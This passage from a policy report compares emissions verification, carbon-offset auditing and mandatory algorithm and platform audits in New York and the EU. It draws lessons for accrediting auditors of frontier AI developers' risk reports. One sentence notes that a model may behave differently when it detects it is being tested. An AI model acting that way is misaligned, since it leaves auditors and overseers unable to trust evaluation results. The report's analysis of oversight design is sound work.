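The international standard ISO 14065 sets requirements for verification firms, and ISO 14066 sets out what their teams must know. Cofrac, France's accreditation body, assesses EU verifiers against ISO 14065 and the EU regulation together, according to its *Accredited EU ETS verifiers according to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067*.

The current ISO 14066 (ISO, 2023) requires the team as a whole to understand auditing, the industry and how to measure the industry's emissions. For instance, a team at a landfill site may need three kinds of industry knowledge, but no single member needs all three. Technical experts can join the team without meeting the competence requirements for verifiers, but they don't count as verifiers.

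The EU is stricter. Its amended regulation (European Commission, 2021) requires every auditor to have experience of both auditing data and monitoring emissions in the industry concerned. A technical expert must understand the basics of auditing and works under the lead auditor's full responsibility. The verifier may hire individuals for parts of the work, but can't outsource the final review or the issuing of the report.

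EU verifiers also need separate accreditation for each category of industry. One category covers cement, lime, glass and ceramics, and another covers primary aluminium, so a firm accredited only for the first can't approve an aluminium smelter's report. By 15 November each year, verifiers tell their accreditation body where and when they plan to work, which lets its staff observe them. Government authorities report any mistakes they find in a verifier's work to the accreditation body, which has three months to respond.

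The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, accredits individuals as well as firms. Its *Application for Accreditation of Verifier of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Data Reports* (2020) lets lead verifiers qualify with four years' experience either compiling inventories of greenhouse gases or other air emissions, or leading audits of environmental data or company accounts. A specialist in oil and gas systems needs two years' experience. For the state's separate transport fuels programme, the board's *California Code of Regulations* requires candidates who qualify through either kind of lead verifier experience to also take general training in verification, an exam and a course on the programme.

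The two routes would suit AI well. A researcher with four years' experience attacking language models and an accountant with four years' experience leading audits could both train as lead auditors and take the same exam. ISACA's credential, by contrast, would exclude the researcher. The exam would have to be demanding, though, or an accountant could lead an audit without being able to question the evaluators' work.

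The EU and California have similar rules on independence. An EU verifier can't check a company's report if any part of the verifier's firm helped write the monitoring plan or set up the monitoring system. In California, a verification firm must assess its conflicts of interest before each job and get the regulator's agreement. The regulator also gives verifiers a list of reporting companies with their conflict-of-interest status, according to the California Air Resources Board's *CARB-Accredited MRR Verifiers of GHG Emissions*.

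Europe and California differ more on rotation. A Californian company must change its verification firm after six consecutive years and wait three years before rehiring it. In the EU the firm can stay, but a lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five consecutive years must then stop verifying it for three years.

### Staffing the cement works

Suppose an audit firm accredited for cement sends three people to the plant. The lead auditor has ten years' experience with kilns and is in her third year of auditing this plant. A second auditor traces the coal and clinker records. A kiln expert joins them for the site visit and notices that a dryer marked "disused" on the company's plan is warm. The second auditor then asks the coal supplier for its invoices and finds the missing 8,000 tonnes.

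A fourth person, the independent reviewer, has done none of this work but has the same qualifications as a lead auditor. The reviewer reads the file and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The verification report names all four people.

Two colleagues couldn't take part. One had led the five verifications before the current lead auditor took over, and was in the last year of his required break. The other was still training, and the firm hadn't yet observed her work on site. If the firm's consulting arm had designed the plant's monitoring system, the whole firm would have had to refuse the job.

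The EU would allow a much smaller team. One person with all the necessary skills could do the verification, and a second person would review it. Few AI auditors could work alone, but the requirement for a qualified reviewer from outside the team would be easy to copy, and the Illinois act doesn't include one.

### Suspended verifiers

The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was the largest early test of paying for emissions reductions. Projects in developing countries earned credits that richer countries could count towards their climate targets. Private firms checked each project before the UN registered it, and later checked the reductions it claimed. One of the hardest questions was whether a project was "additional", meaning that it wouldn't have gone ahead without money from the credits.

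In late 2008 the CDM's executive board suspended DNV, a Norwegian firm that had checked close to half of all registered projects. A spot check had found five breaches of procedure, according to Energy Risk's *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*. The board's reasons included a lack of internal audits, undocumented decisions and staff without the technical expertise their projects required, according to *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*, an article by International Rivers, a campaign group that had called for tougher action. The board suspended the British arm of SGS in September 2009, then TÜV SÜD and, partially, the Korean firm KEMCO in March 2010, about sixteen months after it suspended DNV.

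The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* gives two reasons for suspending TÜV SÜD. The company had approved some projects despite its own concerns about whether they were additional, which made the board doubt that the company's opinions were free of "undue pressure". The board also decided that three months' work in a technical area was too little to show competence. An AI regulator could usefully set a minimum amount of experience for auditors, which the Illinois act doesn't do.

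These suspensions show that a regulator can punish a firm even if much of the market depends on it. DNV continued with existing projects while suspended, but couldn't submit them for registration or request credits. The board reinstated it in February 2009, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). Clients still faced possible delays, but they didn't all have to find a new verifier at once. When the board suspended TÜV SÜD, an analyst told Eco-Business, in *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*, that other verifiers' credits would replace TÜV SÜD's because the UN had such a large backlog to issue. An AI regulator with three auditors would have no similar backlog to draw on if it suspended one of them.

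It is less clear that the suspensions improved verifiers' work. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (July 2010) reported ratings from D for the best firm to F for the worst, and found no improvement since May 2009. Carbon Market Watch campaigns against weak carbon credits, so it isn't neutral. It also noted that the board frequently disagreed with verifiers about whether projects were additional. More training might not have settled those disagreements, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the credits.

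### Credits for reductions that may not exist

Companies also buy carbon credits voluntarily, often to support claims about their climate impact. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reports that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real emissions reductions, even though auditors had checked the projects behind them.

In a longer study, the same two researchers examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to significantly overstate their benefits. All were registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had approved at least one of them. Giles called the findings "evidence of a structural problem with the auditing program" in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects,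 study finds* (2025).

The 64% figure is the share of auditors who had approved at least one of the bad projects, not the share of audits that failed. If each auditor had approved 50 projects, and each project had only a 2% chance of being bad, the chance that an auditor had approved at least one bad project would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Giles and Coglianese chose the 95 projects because researchers had already found fault with them, so the sample can't show how common such projects are. But the 64% figure suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few bad firms.

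### Was it the verifier or the method?

Suppose the developer of a forest project predicts that farmers would clear 1,000 hectares a year without the project. This prediction is the baseline. With the project, they clear 100 hectares. If each hectare stores 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns credits for 900 × 400, or 360,000 tonnes.

The verifier can check the 100 hectares against satellite images. But if the farmers would have cleared only 200 hectares without the project, it saved 40,000 tonnes, and 89% of its credits represent no savings. A 10% error in measuring the cleared land would change the claim by only 4,000 tonnes, or about 1%. A verifier could therefore measure the forest perfectly, follow an approved method exactly and still approve a claim nine times too large.

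DNV lacked necessary expertise, and TÜV SÜD gave approvals despite its doubts. Better training, inspections and protection from clients could have helped with these failures by the verifiers. A stricter verifier can do much less if the approved method allows an inflated baseline, because the method itself has to change.

The two kinds of failure often overlap. ISO 14066 requires teams that assess a planned project to be able to judge whether its baseline is cautious and whether the project is additional. A verifier with those skills should object to an implausible baseline, even if the rules seem to allow it, but verifiers who want repeat business have a reason to keep quiet. Transparency International U.S. blames financial ties between market participants as well as failed audits. Easy measurement doesn't remove this pressure, since auditors in the Gujarat experiment misreported pollution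 that other engineers could measure again.

### Which kind of claim is an AI risk rating?

A single risk report can contain claims of several kinds.

| Claim in the risk report | Closest environmental equivalent | What an auditor can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The filter ran on all traffic last month | Tonnes emitted last year | Whether complete records support it |
| The model can't help design a weapon | A reading from a meter that nobody has calibrated | Whether the tests would have revealed the ability |
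| The risk over the next six months is very low | A forecast of future emissions | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| The model adds little to the danger from other companies' models | A reduction measured against a baseline | Whether the baseline is reasonable |

The first claim resembles a measured emission, but the overall rating looks much more like a carbon credit. Anthropic's estimate of how much it adds to the risk from other developers needs a baseline, just as a forest project does. Suppose a company estimates that an attacker has a 5% chance of making a weapon with its model and a 4% chance using only other companies' models, so that its model adds one percentage point. If the true figure for the other models is 1%, its model adds four points, and further tests of that model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

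ISO distinguishes between verifying claims about the past and validating claims about the future. An auditor verifying a claim can give assurance that it is materially correct, but an auditor validating a forecast judges only whether the assumptions, methods and limits behind it are reasonable. Under these definitions, nobody could give assurance that a future risk is "very low".

An AI auditor could adopt this distinction by giving two opinions, one on the company's records and one on its reasoning. Readers would then be less likely to take a thorough check of the filter's logs as proof of the risk rating. For claims with no agreed criteria, ISO describes a third option, called agreed-upon procedures, in which the auditor carries out specified checks and reports the facts without giving an opinion.

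### Specialisms, methods and rotation

AI auditors could hold separate accreditation for biological misuse, cyberattacks, the security of model weights and the monitoring of AI agents. This would also let a regulator impose narrower penalties. In 2012 the CDM Executive Board suspended a Japanese firm, JACO, in only nine technical areas, according to the board's *Modalities of the Suspension*. Similarly, an AI auditor that had assessed biological misuse poorly could continue to check security. But dividing a small field into specialisms could leave some specialisms with only one qualified firm.

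The EU has recently extended this approach to the emissions from making certain imported goods. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551*, verifiers need separate accreditation for each group of goods, and assessors must watch a representative number of each verifier's staff at work. An accreditation certificate lasts at most five years. Firms that already verify emissions in the same industry inside the EU can apply to extend their existing accreditation.

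Accreditation by specialism doesn't address bad methods. In the EU system, a government authority must approve a company's monitoring plan, and the verifier must report any breach of the monitoring rules it finds, even if the authority approved the plan. Illinois lets an AI developer write most of the rules for its own audit. A public body could instead approve the developer's method for estimating a danger before the developer knows the result, and the auditor could report whether the method still suited the model.

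A regulator can approve a bad method, so official approval isn't enough by itself. Researchers outside the audit system identified the 95 overstated carbon projects. AI developers should therefore publish as much of their methods as they safely can, including their baselines.

Rotation is the easiest rule to copy, but the EU's five-year limit would be far too long for AI risk reports. A company that publishes a report every three to six months would produce 10 to 20 of them in that time. A limit of five reports would replace the lead auditor after 15 to 30 months. Replacing the person is more practical than replacing the firm while there are so few to choose from. The rule needs careful wording. For imported goods, a lead auditor has to take a break after five yearly verifications only if no other lead auditor has verified the plant in that time, so using a substitute for one year would avoid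 the break.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A verifier can weigh coal, test its carbon content and calculate the emissions with settled chemistry, but AI evaluators have no formula for converting test results into the probability of a catastrophe. A kiln gives off the same carbon dioxide whether or not a verifier is watching, while a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

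The 2% and 5% thresholds don't carry over either, because a risk report has no total to take a percentage of. The EU also lets a verifier treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances. AI auditors would have to rely on that kind of judgement much more often.

Environmental rules also change slowly. In 2023 EU legislators decided that airlines would have to report climate effects other than those of carbon dioxide, such as the effects of vapour trails. The European Commission set the rules for verifying these reports two years later, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025). The regulation split accreditation for aviation into one part for carbon dioxide and one for the other effects. An AI accreditor that took two years to add a specialism could miss several generations of models.

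To reduce the delay, the Commission lets verifiers with the existing aviation accreditation check the simpler reports on the new effects, in which the airline has supplied only certain data, such as flight paths. An AI accreditor could likewise let experienced auditors handle simple cases of a new danger while it worked out how to test those auditors on harder ones.

The Commission has also automated some of the work. If its tracking software, or an approved alternative, fills in an airline's report on the new effects and the airline doesn't change it, the report counts as verified. For larger airlines, a verifier still checks that the flights match those in the carbon dioxide report. A computing provider could similarly send records of an AI company's activity to a system that the company can't edit, and software could check every day that each session had a monitor. Daily checks would be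 fast enough for claims that a safeguard was running, but people would still have to judge whether it was good enough.

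## What happened when audits of algorithms and online platforms became compulsory?

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. In New York, researchers found audits from few employers and could not tell whether the others had broken the law. In the EU, nearly every platform published an audit, and most auditors found breaches. But the auditors were most cautious about how platforms assess and reduce serious risks, the part most like an AI risk report.

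### New York's bias audit

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's impact ratio is its own rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is

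0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although anyone suing under another law could use that ratio as evidence.

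The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. It excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool being audited, and anyone with a material financial interest in the employer or the vendor. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it also excludes anyone who works for either during the audit. The definition does not require auditors to have any particular skills. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and learned that, despite the independence rules, some employers had done early audits themselves, arguing that another department counted as independent.

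The audits could also leave out a good deal. The law doesn't cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor may exclude particular periods from the data if the employer discloses this. An auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city meant to avoid unreliable results from tiny samples, but 2% of 50,000 applicants is 1,000 people, which is enough for a meaningful ratio.

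Applicants who don't state their race or sex are also left out of the calculation. Suppose 20 more people in the example had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing people are in one group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

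### Few audits, mostly reassuring

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer can stay outside the law by giving the tool's score no more weight than some other factor, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Twenty-three of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

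Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8, yet auditors had said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. This may have been sensible, because the fine for one continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

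Gerchick and colleagues later gathered a larger set of 116 audits, in 44 reports from 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, which helps explain the difference from the earlier result.

Some audits could hardly have found bias. When an employer has too little data on real applicants, the auditor may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios between groups come out close to 1 however biased the tool is.

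### What went wrong in New York

The vague definition of a covered tool probably did the most harm, because it let employers avoid an audit altogether. The formula for the impact ratio was much clearer, but auditors applied it differently. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The rules on choosing data were looser than the formula, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that a firm acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

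Auditors had poor access to data because the law places duties on employers, while the vendors that build the tools often hold the data. Auditors said that vendors resisted handing it over and that confidentiality agreements made it harder to get. Some employers had never recorded their applicants' race or sex. One assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

The harm done by auditors' lack of skills is harder to judge. The city does not accredit auditors, and the ones Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds ranging from software engineering to occupational psychology. But the auditor who used random scores may have known how little they proved, so that failure may not have come from a lack of skill.

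Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

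These included doubts about auditors' independence, data and methods, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help but rarely did, so in practice it lacked technical skills that other city employees had. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to search for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their figures come from the comptroller.

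Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who sees no notice has little way of knowing that software rejected them. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The EU's annual platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates them, so a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt. Under Article 37, each designated company must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act. Some duties are specific, such as promptly telling people the outcome of their complaints, but others are very broad, such as the duty in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health, elections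 and fundamental rights.

The act has stricter rules for auditors than Local Law 144. Auditors need proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and a record of professional ethics. A firm can't sell related non-audit services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, tie its fee to the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. According to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend improvements unless the opinion is "positive". The intended standard is "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). Emissions verifiers work to the same standard.

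The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Only Wikipedia's audit contained no negative conclusion.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of reports, which were published in late 2025. Of 23 platforms, 19 received a negative overall opinion. The adult site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either platform. KPMG has an interest in how these results look, since it audited TikTok in the first round (*Beyond the Checkbox*, 2026).

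The nineteen negative opinions are less serious than they sound, because failing one duty is normally enough for a negative opinion overall. In the second round, auditors gave a negative conclusion on 6% of individual duties, down from 11% in the first. At a 6% failure rate, a platform with 50 duties would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), assuming failures are independent.

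These failures were mostly on duties that are easy to check. In 43% of the second-round reports, the auditor gave a negative conclusion on the platform's duty to notify people of its decisions about content they had reported. Only 5% had a negative conclusion on the basic duty to assess systemic risks, and 9% on the duty to reduce them. On each of those two risk duties, auditors reached no conclusion for about one platform in six.

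A late notification is easy to prove, but the act has no benchmark for an adequate risk assessment. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked whether a process existed and whether the paperwork matched it. For example, a platform must assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for deciding when this applies, but did not say that any particular launch had needed an assessment.

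### X changes its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was less cautious, and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found, among other faults, that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it.

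The Commission was already investigating X over the same duties. X cited the investigation as a reason not to follow FTI's recommendations, and then hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

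BDO followed this advice and gave X no negative conclusion on any duty in the second round. X may have had other reasons to change firms, and some EU rules for other kinds of audit require such changes. But only two of the 19 original platforms changed auditors, and other audit firms will have noticed that the harshest auditor lost its client.

On 5 December 2025, shortly after the second-round reports appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It found, among other things, that X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data. The Commission had been investigating X's compliance with those rules since 2023, and BDO's policy was to give no conclusion on matters under investigation. The Commission had not yet ruled on systemic risk, so no one could tell from its findings whether FTI had been right.

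The Commission had opened 15 investigations by January 2026 and concluded three, two with binding promises from the platform and one with a fine. Three cases are too few to test the auditors' accuracy. Future tests will also be harder because auditors often gave no conclusion on the duties on which the Commission will publish findings.

### What went wrong in the EU

Vague criteria were the main weakness here too, though they led to weak conclusions more than to missing audits. Auditors disagreed about how an investigation should affect their overall opinion. According to KPMG, X received a negative opinion because of the number of open investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no opinion for the same reason.

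Auditors had much better access than in New York, but there were still gaps. X's assessment was missing, for example, and the auditors of the fashion retailer Zalando said they had too little evidence to judge whether it had met several of its duties. Readers have less information than the auditors, because many reports describe the methods and evidence only vaguely.

This vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether the auditors lacked skills. KPMG found that no platform had good enough controls on its recommender system, the software that chooses what users see, for an auditor to rely on those controls alone. The auditors therefore had to test the systems themselves, which takes technical knowledge. An accounting firm may have that knowledge and still avoid a definite conclusion for fear of being sued, so cautious reports are weak evidence of incompetence.

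The Commission has much stronger powers than New York's regulator, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But it has used them slowly. By the end of 2025, it had not formally addressed auditors' practice of withholding conclusions or imposed a separate penalty on X for ignoring its auditor.

### The defence of the early audits

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that Local Law 144 was like the first pancake, which is always pretty awful but has to come before the others. The law did change some companies' practices. Another auditor said that clients had begun to think about responsible use of AI and now had a single document describing their system. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using the tools covered by the law for jobs in New York, though perhaps only to avoid the audit.

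The EU has better evidence of progress. KPMG reports that most platforms had a general framework for assessing risks by the second round, whereas a common complaint in the first was that they lacked a formal process. Compliance staff also understood the act better. Between 13% and 25% of conclusions on each rule for recommender systems were negative in the first round, and none were in the second.

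However, the share of negative conclusions can fall without platforms improving, because KPMG's overall percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. For example, if auditors reach negative conclusions on 11 of 100 duties one year and withhold five of those conclusions the next, the negative share falls from 11% to 6 out of 95, or about 6%. Auditors withheld conclusions in the first round too, so this probably explains only part of the fall.

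Both laws have also given auditors practice. Eleven firms had audited hiring tools by November 2024, and the big accounting firms have done two rounds of platform audits. Others can now criticize the auditors' work too. Gerchick and colleagues could discover the random scores only because the hiring law had made employers publish their audits.

The scope of the EU audits is still growing. The third cycle, covering 2025 and 2026, adds a code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

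### Which weaknesses will audits of AI developers repeat?

The Illinois act avoids more of these weaknesses than the White House accord does.

| Weakness | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide whether they need an audit | Mostly avoided, through thresholds for computing and revenue | Avoided for the six signatories, but signing was voluntary |
| Vague criteria | Repeated: the developer writes most of its own rules | Repeated: controls must work "as intended" |
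| Poor access | Mostly avoided: the auditor can see unredacted material | Left to the contract |
| Missing skills | Partly avoided: the auditor must be competent, but nobody checks in advance | Repeated: no stated requirement |
| Weak enforcement | Partly repeated: fines exist, but the state has no duty to check the audits | Repeated: no penalties |

Illinois will be able to notice a missing audit much more easily than New York can, because its requirement covers only a handful of companies and each must send the state a redacted copy. A developer with a bad result may still be tempted to accept a fine instead of publishing it, as New York employers may have done, but the state would almost certainly notice. The developer would have a better chance of hiding the worst findings through redactions.

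Auditors should also have better access, because a frontier developer controls its own models, whereas a New York employer had to ask a vendor for data.

The EU's experience with auditing systemic risk is a more worrying precedent for Illinois. Auditors there had legal access, professional standards and the backing of large firms, yet most checked only procedures when the law gave them no benchmark. An Illinois auditor will have the same excuse for doing so when a developer's framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

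An Illinois auditor would find it harder to justify refusing to give a conclusion during an investigation, because the report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. But the act would not stop a developer from hiring a more cautious auditor the next year, as X did.
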